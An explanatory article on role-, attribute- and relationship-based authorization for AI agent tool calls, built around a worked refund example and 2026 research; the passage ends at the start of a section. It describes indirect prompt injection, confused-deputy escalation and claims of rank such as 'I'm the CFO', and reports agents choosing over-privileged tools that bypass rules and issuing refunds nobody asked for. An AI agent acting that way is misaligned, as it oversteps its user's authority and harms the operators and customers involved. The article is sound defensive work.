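# Role-, attribute- and relationship-based access control for AI agent tool calls

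## What has to be decided when an agent calls a tool

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a large language model to act on other software, for example to look up a record, edit a file, send an email or pay out money. The model itself produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a request that makes software outside the model read, change or send something. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counted 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over those months, tools that change something grew from 27% to 65% of use, estimated from downloads because Stein could not see the calls themselves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, treats the tool call as the point where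 a model's plan becomes an outside action.

When an agent calls a tool, some part of the system has to authorize the call, which means deciding whether an identified person or program may perform a given action on a given resource. Role-based access control (RBAC) uses the requester's roles, such as "support staff". Attribute-based access control (ABAC) uses attributes of the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances, such as an amount or the time of day. Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) checks are based on whether a path of stored relationships connects the requester to the resource, as when someone manages the account that owns a file. All three predate tool-using agents, and Surapani and colleagues find that none fits agents cleanly.

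### A complaint from Acme

Suppose Alice works on a company's support team and handles the account of a customer, Acme. Acme has complained about an order, and Alice asks an agent named "helper" to resolve the complaint. Helper calls read_document(case-file) to read a file in the Acme folder, and issue_refund(order-88, 180 dollars). The company lets team members refund orders from their own accounts, up to 200 dollars, while a case is open. An agent may do only what its user may do, and only for the current task.

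A colleague who knew the rule would wave both calls through. Software has to break the rule into facts and find each one somewhere.

| Fact | Where the system could find it |
|---|---|
| Alice belongs to the support team | Staff directory |
| Alice handles Acme | Account assignments |
| The case file sits in the Acme folder | Document store |
| Order-88 is an Acme order | Order database |
| The Acme case is open | Case system |
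| The refund is for 180 dollars | The call itself |
| Helper is working for Alice | The credential sent with the call |
| This complaint is helper's current task | A record made when Alice handed over the job, if anyone made one |

Alice can read the case file because she handles Acme and the file is in Acme's folder, so the file's own record doesn't need to mention her. Checking the 200-dollar limit only requires comparing two numbers. The three models differ largely in which of these facts they can easily represent.

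### From proposed call to execution

The software that runs the agent gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that defines the inputs it accepts. To call a tool, the model outputs the tool's name and a set of argument values. At this point the call is only text, and the software can either run it or discard it. A refund, for example, isn't issued until the software runs the call.

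In a system with proper controls, the call stops at an enforcement point, which sends a query to a policy engine and runs the tool only if the engine allows it. Standards documents call these the policy enforcement point (PEP) and the policy decision point (PDP). The OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body, published a standard for this exchange in January 2026 so that a company can combine an enforcement point from one supplier with an engine from another. The standard, *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), defines a query with a subject, an action, a resource and, optionally, a context. The engine returns true or false, and if it returns false, the request must not go forward.

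A draft from February 2026 fits MCP tools into this form. Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, have each tool's definition include a mapping, which tells the enforcement point how to build the question from the call's arguments and from the access token, a digital credential that accompanies the call. For the refund, the question could look like this:

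- Subject: the user Alice
- Action: issue_refund
- Resource: order-88
- Context: the agent helper, the Acme case, 180 dollars

Helper's software sends the call to a gateway, a program that stands in front of the tool server. The gateway builds the question and sends it to the policy engine. If the engine permits the call, the gateway passes it on, the tool server issues the refund, and the result goes back into the model's context, where it may influence the next call. Without a gateway, the tool server itself sends the question to the engine. Helper's software may also check in advance, but the server has no particular reason to trust a check made on the caller's side.

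*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a checkpoint of this kind, built as a hook inthe agent framework, which must wait for the hook before running any tool. Over 1,000 measurements, the median decision took 53 milliseconds. The hook denies the call if the policy is missing or the agent's credential has expired, which engineers call failing closed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) justifies this approach on the grounds that a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse people, who soon complain, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people lets them in and may go unnoticed.

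Deciding where to put the checkpoint is harder. Surapani and colleagues compare six positions, from a guard right beside the model to the service that holds the resource, and recommend checks at several of them. A guard near the model has access to the task and the earlier steps, but calls that take another route bypass it. The service that holds the resource is much harder to bypass, but it often receives only a valid credential, with no information about Alice or her complaint.

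A person can also check an agent's tool calls. The Model Context Protocol specification (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning a model can discover and invoke them automatically. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny an invocation. An agent that makes hundreds of calls would soon tire the person approving them.

### Having a tool and being allowed to use it

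Authentication establishes who is calling, not whether the refund is allowed. A valid token can show that the request comes from helper and that helper is working for Alice, but it would show the same thing if helper asked to refund order-91, which belongs to a customer Alice has never dealt with.

Even if issue_refund is on helper's list of tools, each call to it still has to be authorized. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes capability gating, which controls which tools an agent can see, from per-call authorization, which decides whether a specific call with its actual values is allowed. A schema can't replace per-call authorization, because it rejects a refund amount that isn't a number but accepts any well-formed order number, whoever the order belongs to.

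Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of two frameworks for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of a toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three limit which tools or actions the agent has, but by default none checks the argument values against a policy before running the call. In a test with a mock merchant, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output containing a call to redirect the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's normal path made the change. When the same call had to pass through a checkpoint named ScopeGate, it failed because the account was not on the merchant's list of verified accounts.

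The audit covers only particular versions and default settings. A developer can add the missing check, and Stripe's remote service may do more than its public toolkit. But on this evidence, a developer who connects a refund tool would be wrong to assume that the framework enforces permissions.

### Whose authority is at stake

Security engineers use the word principal for a person, agent or service whose authority a system can identify and limit. On an ordinary web page, the obvious principal is the user who logged in. Surapani and colleagues count five kinds in an agent system, and the Acme complaint could involve all of them. Alice is the user. The company that set up helper, chose its tools and supplied its credentials is the operator. Helper is the main agent, and it may start a sub-agent, for example to search old tickets. The refund service is the tool server. Their authority differs.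 For example, the operator can forbid something Alice asks for, or give helper a tool she has no right to use.

The usual guide to how much authority each of them should have is the principle of least privilege. In Saltzer and Schroeder's wording, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", which limits the damage from an accident or error. For an agent, Surapani and colleagues apply the principle to the list of tools, the choice of tool at each step, the arguments, the data that comes back and any authority a sub-agent receives. For example, Helper's ticket-searching sub-agent needs permission to read tickets but not to issue refunds.

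Nobody knows in advance exactly what helper will need, since it may learn about order-88 only by reading the case file. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that the first grant must therefore leave room for useful discovery while still limiting what follows. Developers are tempted to avoid this problem by granting broad credentials at the start.

A related principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. An agent allowed to read the case file therefore needs a separate check before it issues the refund. Another refund an hour later needs its own check, because the case may have closed in between. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since someone's authority may have changed.

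The problem these principles are meant to prevent is often a confused deputy, a program that uses its own or a third party's authority to serve a requester who lacks it. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which recounts an incident at a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its home directory so that it could save usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

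The user had no authority over the billing file, but the compiler did, for a good reason. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, its user and its home directory, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. He proposed replacing file names with capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and did not have one.

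Agents recreate the compiler's position very easily. Suppose the operator gives helper an account that can refund any order in the company, and Alice, by mistake or otherwise, asks for a refund on another team's order. If the refund service looks only at helper's credential, it pays. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) puts the condition in symbols. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of requester and resource. A confused deputy arises when an agent accesses a resource although

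(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R.

For example, an employee may ask an agent for everyone's salary when the agent can open the personnel database and the employee cannot. The requester may also be another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission sending a request to one that has it, and notes that developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind an instruction.

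The rule that helper may do only what Alice may do targets this failure. To apply it, the policy engine needs information about both Alice and helper. In *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, a later account of their drafts for agents, Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026) add that a decision must also consider the relationship between user and agent, because Alice's right to refund order-88 doesn't entitle an agent working for somebody else to refund it.

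### What differs from ordinary software

If the refund process were a conventional application, its steps would be set in code, and a reviewer could check the possible paths before anyone used it. An agent determines its path as it runs. Zhou and Zhang attribute the difficulty to the path's source, natural language that mixes instructions with outside observations. Given the same complaint on two days, helper might read the file and issue a refund on Monday, but on Tuesday search Alice's email and send the file to an outside service for a summary. Permission for Monday's path does not necessarily cover Tuesday's, even if both satisfy the customer.

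The mixture also lets outsiders influence the model. Acme's case file may well contain emails from people outside the company. If one of these emails includes a request for a refund on order-91, that request enters the model's context along with Alice's, and the model may act on it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Mellafe Zuvic assumes that it will sometimes succeed, and so treats the model as an untrusted parser, a component that turns text into proposed actions but does not decide whether they are allowed.

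Measurements support the caution, though results vary a great deal by model. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which the attacker's text presented the forbidden action as a step needed for the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in about 60% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models in about 19%, though one flagship never attempted it. The attempts took place in a sandbox, and newer models may do better, but a company that runs many agents has a strong incentive to pick cheap models.

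A check outside the model can stop such calls however the model interprets the text. Uchibeke, whose company develops this kind of check, offered a $5,000 bounty to people who could talk an agent into breaking its limits. They succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, but none of 879 attempts succeeded under a restrictive one. Any policy can stop every attack by refusing enough calls, so the effect on legitimate calls also matters. ScopeGate blocked all 48 of Mellafe Zuvic's prepared attacks and allowed all ten harmless calls, which is encouraging, though the sample is small. Neither check would catch a refund that satisfies the policy but that Alice never wanted.

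These decisions depend on where the policy engine gets its facts. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from the model's output, directly or indirectly, because text that can corrupt the call could then also corrupt the check. The order number and the amount have to come from the call, because they are what the engine is checking. But the engine should look up who owns the order in the order database.

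The current task is hard to verify. In the worked example in Tulshibagwale and Olivier's February draft, the identities of the user and the agent come from the access token, but the number of the case the agent is working on comes from the call's arguments, which the model wrote. An engine that accepts this number as proof of the task is relying on the text it is supposed to check. It needs an independent record of what Alice asked for, which most systems don't have. OAuth, the standard behind many access tokens, expresses permissions as scopes such as "files.read", and Surapani and colleagues point out that such a scope does not encode the purpose of a task or when the task ends. Someone still has to turn a goal such as "Resolve the complaint" into limits that a machine can test.

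## Role-based access control applied to tool calls

In RBAC, a company grants permissions to roles and gives each person one or more roles. If Alice moves from support to sales, an administrator changes her role instead of editing her individual permissions. The idea goes back to the shared computer systems of the 1970s. NIST, the US standards institute, credits a 1992 paper by Ferraiolo and Kuhn with introducing a formal model. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) expanded it into a family of models, and *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) set out the version that became a US national standard in 2004.

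### The decision as a formula

The basic model has a set of users U, a set of roles R, a set of permissions P and a set of sessions S. Two relations connect them:

- User assignment, UA ⊆ U × R, records which users hold which roles.
- Permission assignment, PA ⊆ P × R, records which permissions each role carries.

For the purpose of a check, a permission is a pair of an operation and an object, such as (read_document, case-file). A session is a stretch of work by one user, who activates some or all of the roles they hold. If roles(s) is the set of roles active in session s, the decision is:

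allow(s, operation, object) is true exactly when some role r in roles(s) has ((operation, object), r) ∈ PA.

Both papers treat a user as a human for simplicity, but Sandhu and colleagues note that the concept can include "intelligent autonomous agents". Helper could therefore be a user with its own roles. Having it work inside Alice's session instead has its own problems, but suppose for now that it does, and that her only active role is acme-handler.

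Before the engine can decide anything, an administrator has to choose what counts as an object. *Fine-Grained Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, a guide for developers, uses the tool itself, so that acme-handler would carry a permission to call issue_refund. The administrator could also use individual records, so that the role would carry the pair (issue_refund, order-88). The choice affects the answers:

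| Call | If objects are tools | If objects are records |
|---|---|---|
| read_document(case-file) | Allow | Allow |
| issue_refund(order-88, 180 dollars) | Allow | Allow |
| issue_refund(order-91, 180 dollars), another customer's order | Allow | Deny |
| issue_refund(order-88, 18,000 dollars) | Allow | Allow |
| issue_refund(order-88, 180 dollars), after the case closes | Allow | Allow |

Both of helper's real calls pass either way. Using records also stops the refund on order-91, but someone has to add a new pair to acme-handler every time Acme places an order. Sandhu and colleagues let one permission cover a whole group of objects, such as all of a department's files, and leave the method up to each system. The last two rows are wrong in both columns.

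### Hierarchies and conflicting roles

In a role hierarchy, a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. The developers' guide describes an office assistant with eight tools. Employees can search documents, file tickets and send notifications. Managers can also use three finance tools, and administrators can also query databases and manage accounts. The engine accepts a permission that belongs to an active role or to any role below it. A user can activate a junior role alone, so a team leader could have a helper work with only the authority of ordinary support staff.

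Role inheritance also spreads mistakes, because a dangerous tool added to the employee role becomes available to everyone. As a safeguard, *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a maximum set of permissions that an agent can't exceed, whatever its roles inherit.

The standard also includes separation of duty, which keeps one person from controlling both halves of a sensitive process. An administrator names a set of roles and a number n. Under a static constraint, no user may hold n or more of those roles. Under a dynamic constraint, a user may hold that many, but no session may have n or more active at once. In an example from Ferraiolo and colleagues, a cashier who is also a cashier supervisor must close the cash drawer before switching roles.

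These constraints are weaker for agents. Sandhu and colleagues warn that they fail if one person has two user identifiers. Helper and a sub-agent it starts may well have separate identifiers, so one could request a large refund and the other approve it. Dynamic constraints also don't stop helper from passing on what it has read. When it drops a role that let it read confidential files, it loses the tool, but the text stays in the model's context. It can then activate a role that lets it send email and send the text, without ever having both roles active.

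### A ceiling on an agent's tools

When roles are applied to tool calls, each role is a short list of tools that an administrator can read. It limits what an agent of a given type can do, however badly its model behaves, but the limit tends to be loose. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, observes that company agents typically hold every tool their role might need for any task, and proposes keeping the role as the outer limit while narrowing the set of tools for each task.

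Even a loose limit on an agent's tools can help a lot. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) had a user get ordinary support from an agent and then press it to delete accounts, saying that a manager had approved this verbally. They ran six models ten times each. A destructive call went through in 23 of 60 trials when every tool was available, and in none when the session could load only the support role. The authors sell the system they tested, and they simulated its authorization layer, but the result is hardly surprising because the router refuses any tool outside the loaded roles.

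Somebody still has to decide which tools each role includes. Companies often use role mining, which looks for patterns in records of who has had which permissions. A new agent has no such records, and frequent use of a tool doesn't prove that the agent needs it. In *PRISM*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead ran agents in a sandbox, took tools away and measured how often the task still succeeded. In one task, an agent had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Removing the tool for reading cloud files cut the success rate from 93% to 5%. Removing the command-line tool made no measurable difference, although agents used it in 31% of runs when it was available.

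PRISM produced an average of 6.7 roles from such experiments, with 9.9 tools each, compared with 45.7 tools under full access. Agents completed 78.2% of tasks, against 79.4% with full access. In 486 prompt-injection cases, the share in which an agent carried out at least one high-risk action fell from 58.2% to 6.1%. With a standard role-mining method, agents had 21.4 tools per role and completed only 64.2% of tasks. These results come from simulated environments and models that are now old, and Luo and colleagues expect success to fall if the agent's tasks change and nobody updates the roles.

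### Who activates a role

Sandhu and colleagues let users decide when to activate a role, so they can keep a powerful one off until they need it. If the model makes this decision, the component that the policy is supposed to restrain decides how much authority it has. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 models chose a tool with more privileges than the task needed in more than 30% of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes an agent that was enrolling a student when an ordinary tool returned a temporary error. The agent switched to an administrative tool that bypassed the school's rules instead of trying again or using another ordinary tool.

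Stettler and colleagues let the model choose which roles to load from a set that the system fixes at the start of the session. Once the model loads a role, that role's tools stay available, so its authority can grow during the session but not shrink. The RBAC standard includes a function for dropping an active role. Loading roles also takes extra steps, which some models get wrong. On a request that needed two roles, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 7 of 10 trials, compared with all 10 when it had every tool from the start.

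In PRISM, a separate program chooses the agent's role. It reads only the task description and chooses before any tool runs, so malicious text in a file that the agent opens later can't change the role. The program picked the right role 94.6% of the time. When it is unsure, it grants only the tools that the two most likely roles share and asks the user about the rest. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

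### Choosing permissions for a plan

Another approach is to wait until the agent has a plan and then work out the least authority the plan requires. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this with a hierarchy inspired by RBAC, in which OAuth scopes take the place of roles. The system reads a service's public documentation to find which methods, or individual operations, each scope allows. It places scope A below scope B if B allows everything that A allows.

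The agent submits its planned calls, and a solver chooses the cheapest set of scopes that covers them. Let x(v) be 1 if the solver chooses scope v and 0 otherwise. The solver minimizes

Σ cost(v) · x(v), such that at least one chosen scope allows each planned call.

The solver weights each scope by the number of methods it allows and minimizes the total weight. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call can give a worse answer, because many calls work with several scopes. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 methods can be reached through more than one branch of the hierarchy. Suppose one call works with a scope of three methods or a scope of four, and another works only with the scope of four. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call selects both scopes, with a total weight of seven, while the solver selects only the larger one, with a weight of four.

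If the plan needs new scopes, the user can refuse them or allow them once, for the session, or permanently. A checker then blocks any call outside the granted scopes. Session grants expire when the session ends, much as active roles do in RBAC.

Zhu and colleagues tested this approach on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, using requests written by a language model. When they had leading models of late 2025 choose the scopes instead, the models found the least permissive sufficient set 70–83% of the time, while two open models did so 20–34% of the time. The solver and checker added 1–6% to running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the users were.

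The method also identified six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more authority than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes covering 50 API methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra scopes allowed it to change and delete emails, although the interface advertised only read access.

The set of scopes with the lowest cost is not necessarily the safest. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues use their cost model to settle ties and trade-offs, but don't discuss whether the best solution is unique. One set of scopes may allow extra reading and another extra deleting, so that neither set contains the other. A cost based on the number of methods treats the two as equally serious, though a developer can substitute a different cost.

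Zhou and Zhang note that the result also depends on the plan. If text in an email leads the agent to add a deletion to its plan, the solver will find the smallest scope that permits deletion, and the user has to refuse it. If the agent already has permission to send email, MiniScope doesn't stop it from writing to the wrong person. Zhu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover calls to the same tool with different arguments. Their hierarchy also merges two Google Calendar scopes, one for public events and one for events the user owns, because both allow the same methods.

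### How 120 roles become 720

About seven roles are enough for PRISM because each role lists tools without specifying whose records those tools can access. Suppose a company has 40 customer accounts and three levels of access: reading files, issuing refunds and managing the account. The refund role for one customer can't include permissions for another customer's orders, so the company needs 40 × 3 = 120 roles for its staff.

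Now suppose the company runs five types of agent, each with its own limits. An agent that drafts replies should have less authority over Acme than one that settles complaints. If the company makes a separate version of each role for each type, it adds 5 × 120 = 600 roles, for a total of 720. With 4,000 accounts, the total would be 72,000. Engineers call this role explosion. A hierarchy removes some repetition inside the roles but doesn't reduce their number.

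A total of 720 roles is plausible for a large system. Sandhu and colleagues wrote in 1996 that large systems could have hundreds or thousands of roles, and that managing them was a formidable task. Much of the growth is avoidable, though. If the engine checked Alice's role and helper's role separately and required both to allow the call, 120 + 5 = 125 roles could be enough. But a session in the standard model has only one user, so the second check would have to happen outside the formula.

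### The 200-dollar limit and the open case

Adding roles would not help with the last two rows of the table. The formula takes a session, an operation and an object. Refunds of 180 dollars and 18,000 dollars on order-88 have the same three inputs, so they must get the same answer, whatever the administrator puts in UA and PA. Closing the Acme case changes neither the inputs nor the two relations, so the answer stays the same. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) makes a similar criticism of OAuth scopes, which cover an operation such as "initiate a transfer" but not the particular values a task calls for.

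An administrator could get around this by defining an issue_small_refund operation and granting only that. But then some program has to compare the refund of 180 with the limit of 200 to decide which operation the call is, and that program is enforcing the limit. A program could also give Alice a refund role when the case opens and remove it when the case closes. This can work well if the program updates the role promptly, but the rule about open cases is then in the program's code, where someone reviewing the roles won't find it.

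Stettler and colleagues tested an amount limit by having a user demand a 1,200-dollar refund from an agent whose role had a limit of 500 dollars. With no restrictions, refunds went through in 54 of 60 trials. When the researchers limited agents to the support role but did not cap the refund tool, the agents mostly behaved well, but the software would not have stopped a full refund. When the role carried a cap, no refund above 500 dollars went through, though only one model tried to exceed it. In nine trials, the agent issued a 500-dollar partial refund that nobody had asked for, which the cap permitted.

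### Adding parameters to roles

The cap in that experiment is part of a parameterised role, which has blanks that the company fills in for each holder. A single role, refund-handler(account, limit), could replace Acme's refund role and the 39 others like it. Alice would hold refund-handler(Acme, 200 dollars). The three levels of access would need three role templates instead of 120 roles, and the refund limit would be easy to state.

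To use Alice's role, however, the engine must check whether order-88 belongs to Acme, which is a relationship between an order and an account, and whether 180 is at most 200, which is a test on an attribute of the call. Similarly, the critical-infrastructure system's role for network engineers contains an attribute test that allows a call only if the data center's name begins with "dc1-", "dc2-" or "dc3-".

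Some systems keep the role simple and limit where it applies. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a table records which roles may use which tools, and a separate filter restricts the data. A manager of Store A who searches for tickets gets only Store A's tickets, although the tool can search them all. This avoids creating a separate role for every store. But the filter depends on relationship data, namely which store the manager runs and which store each ticket belongs to.

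Temporal RBAC switches roles on and off at set times, so it can limit a role to office hours. Access then depends on the time of day, which is an attribute of the circumstances. Cases don't open and close on a timetable, so the case system would have to switch the role on and off, and who gets a refund would then depend on the case's status. Roles and attributes have been combined since at least 2002, the date the ORBIT Lab bibliography on RBAC gives for a paper by Al-Kahtani and Sandhu on assigning roles to users according to their attributes.

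Extended roles aren't wrong, and other models can in turn simulate plain RBAC, but the extensions give up some of the ease of auditing that made roles attractive. An auditor can look up in PA which refunds a plain role allows Alice to make. If her role is refund-handler(Acme, 200 dollars), limited to open cases, the auditor also has to check the order database and the case system, and the answer may be different the next day.

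## Attribute-based access control applied to tool calls

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) uses rules that refer to facts such as who owns order-88 or whether the Acme case is open. NIST's *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo et al., 2014) defines an attribute as a name with a value, such as team = support. An access decision applies a policy to the attributes of the subject making the request, the attributes of the object, and environment conditions such as the time of day. A role is one attribute of the subject, so RBAC is in some ways a special case of ABAC.

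Sometimes no rule matches a request, and sometimes two rules disagree, so a policy also needs a default decision and a way to resolve conflicts. Hu and colleagues call the rules for resolving conflicts a metapolicy and let each organization choose its own. Cedar, an open-source policy language that several agent systems use, denies by default, and any matching prohibition overrides every permission:

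allow(request) is true exactly when at least one permit rule matches the request and no forbid rule matches it.

*Brain API* (2026) points out that if Cedar allowed requests by default, every policy would allow any request it didn't explicitly forbid. A company that had written only permit rules would be allowing everything.

### The refund rule, for 180 and 250 dollars

Suppose Alice handles two accounts, Acme and Birch. The company's refund rule could be:

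permit issue_refund if user.team = support ∧ order.account ∈ user.accounts ∧ order.case_status = open ∧ call.amount ≤ 200

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∈ means "is one of". For two possible refunds on order-88, the engine gets:

| Condition | Value found | 180 dollars | 250 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| user.team = support | support | True | True |
| order.account ∈ user.accounts | Acme, in {Acme, Birch} | True | True |
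| order.case_status = open | open | True | True |
| call.amount ≤ 200 | 180 or 250 | True | False |
| Decision | | Allow | Deny |

The larger refund is denied by default because no permit rule matches it, not because a rule prohibits it. A refund on order-91 is denied for the same reason, since it fails the second condition, and so is any refund after the case closes, which fails the third. The rule replaces all 40 of the company's refund roles, and a new customer needs no new rule.

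Suppose the company adds the rule `forbid issue_refund if order.fraud_hold = true`. If order-88 is under a fraud hold, both rules match the 180-dollar refund, and the engine denies it.

### Tool arguments as attributes

The amount is an argument of the tool call, and NIST's definition has no obvious place for it. Hu and colleagues say that operations don't have attributes, although their abstract lists requested operations among the things that have them. The amount doesn't fit well as an environment condition either, because environment conditions should be tamper-proof and the model writes the amount. The definition that Surapani and colleagues use includes attributes of actions.

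Policy systems for agents add the tool call's arguments to the authorization request. In AgentCore, an AWS service for running agents, each MCP tool becomes a Cedar action, and its parameters become typed fields under `context.input` (AWS, *policy schema constraints*). A Cedar rule has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope that limits which principals, actions and resources it covers, and optional "when" and "unless" conditions (*AutoCedar*, 2026). A validator checks the rule against a schema, so it can catch a misspelled attribute before anyone relies on the rule.

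The validator can't check whether a rule matches the company's intent. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is meant to let only a user named John process refunds, up to and including $500. Its rule tests `context.input.amount < 500`, which would deny a refund of exactly $500.

The same method can limit more than amounts. Uchibeke provides 21 ready-made policies, and the one for refunds also checks the currency and the reason code. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that limits file paths, web addresses, message recipients and the size of written files. Rules can also depend on the time, and they can do more than allow or deny a call. For example, a rule can hold a software release outside office hours until a person approves it.

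Each of these checks concerns a single call, so five refunds of 180 dollars would all pass the 200-dollar limit. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that Cedar is stateless by design, which makes rules about the order of actions difficult. A separate program can keep a running total and supply it as an attribute, such as user.refunded_today.

Tools can have attributes too. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) label agents, tools and databases in advance and write rules about which paths information may take between them. They report that no attack in their benchmarks succeeded. Labels on tools, like plain roles, can't limit the size of a refund.

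### From the order database to the decision

When Acme places order-88, the shop's software writes account = Acme in the order database. The database is the authority for the attribute order.account, much as a personnel department is for job titles. When helper calls issue_refund, the call contains only the order number and the amount. A component that Hu and colleagues call the policy information point uses the order number to look up the account, possibly in a cache. The engine then checks the account assignments to see whether Acme is one of Alice's accounts.

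The two systems may use different names for the same thing, such as "account" and "customer", so someone has to maintain a mapping between them. Hu and colleagues also suggest recording information about each attribute, such as how recent its value is and how far to trust its source. A rule can then require a recent value before allowing a large refund.

Fetching attribute values often takes longer than evaluating the rule. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, measured a proxy, a program that sits between agents and their tools and filters the list of tools an agent can see. The median request took 1.5 milliseconds on one machine, of which the database query took 1.4 and the attribute check 0.002. Kodathala's gateway, which evaluates its policy locally, added at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. If a company's attributes are spread over four systems, the total time will probably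 depend mostly on the slowest one.

If the lookup fails or the order has no recorded account, the permit rule can't be true, so the engine denies the refund, which is inconvenient but safe. A missing attribute is more dangerous in a prohibition. If the fraud system is down and the engine skips rules it can't evaluate, the prohibition doesn't apply and the refund goes through. A safer policy permits a refund only if order.fraud_hold exists and is false.

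Uchibeke's system has to handle this problem because its policies consist of conditions for denying a call. Once an agent has the right to use a tool, the engine denies the call if any of these conditions is true, such as amount > limit, and otherwise allows it. A call with no amount might therefore be allowed. To prevent this, each policy lists the fields it requires, and the engine denies any call it can't evaluate. In Uchibeke's bounty contest, this accounted for 173 denials, about 7% of the total, and many of these calls may have been deliberately malformed.

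A wrong value is harder to notice than a missing one. If someone files order-91 under Acme by mistake, the engine allows the refund and logs an ordinary decision. Hu and colleagues warn that subjects must not be able to change an object's attributes to influence the outcome. A subject that can change an attribute used in a rule can, in effect, do whatever the rule controls. This risk is easy to overlook with agents. Suppose helper also has an update_order tool, meant for correcting addresses, that accepts a new account too. Malicious text in an email could lead helper to move order-91 to Acme and then refund it, and the engine would allow both calls.

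### Facts and claims

The refund rule can safely use the amount the model wrote, because the tool will pay exactly that amount, as long as the call that runs is the one the engine checked. But the model can write an argument such as `manager_approved = true` when no manager has approved anything, so a rule that grants authority based on that argument lets the agent authorize itself.

The same applies to attributes of the user and the agent. Uppala gave three models 200 tasks that tempted them to use tools outside their job. In one, someone tells an analytics agent, "I'm the CFO", and demands an urgent refund of $5,000. On tasks with such claims of rank, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a forbidden tool 96% of the time without guidance and 22% of the time when its instructions listed the permitted tools. The models had to pick a tool, which probably raised these figures. With Uppala's proxy, the figure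 was zero because the agent's role comes from a signed token, so a claim in the conversation doesn't change it.

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that can refer to the agent's identity, the tool, its arguments, the target address and the session's history. But the design lets the agent's side of the system supply its own role and trust level. This is reasonable if the company controls that software and the model can't alter the values. However, an attacker who takes over the machine running the agent can choose the role.

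Kodathala's gateway verifies who the user is without relying on the agent software. Each user signs every message with a secret key, and the gateway ties each tool call to the latest message it has verified. Kodathala tested this by replaying nine cases from a published study of agent failures. Limits on arguments alone stopped four of them. Adding signed identities also stopped the other five, in which someone posed as the agent's owner and used a tool that the owner was entitled to use. Kodathala reimplemented the competing design instead of running the original, so the results are better evidence about identity checks than about any rival product.

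Verifying identity doesn't help when malicious text reaches an agent working for the right user. In a simulated bank, Kodathala's gateway used a list of known payees to stop all seven calls that served the attacker. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80%.

For some arguments, a rule can require evidence from another system. In AgentCore, the resource in a rule is the gateway and the only context is the tool's input, so an ordinary rule can't look up who owns order-88. AWS also offers rules that refer to earlier calls, such as one that permits a transfer only to an account that a balance lookup returned within the past hour. The account number then has to appear in the bank's records. But the model also chose which account to look up, so the lookup needs its own limits.

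*ToolFence* (2026) applies a similar idea to every parameter. The system fixes some values before the agent starts, takes others from a named field in an earlier tool's result, and lets the agent choose the rest, provided that no authority depends on them. For a refund, the order number could come from a search of Acme's orders, while the agent could write the note to the customer freely. *MetaPermit* (2026) has a language model judge whether a call's inputs fit the user's request and treats the verdict as an attribute, which brings a model's judgment back into the access decision.

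### A policy proxy in 3,621 trials

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger tests of attribute rules on tool calls. The paper's proxy sits between the agent and a company's systems. A connector translates each call into a principal, an action, a resource and a set of fields, and Cedar rules then permit the call, deny it or hold it for a person to review. The platform supplies the agent's identity separately from the call's arguments, so the agent can't choose a more permissive policy.

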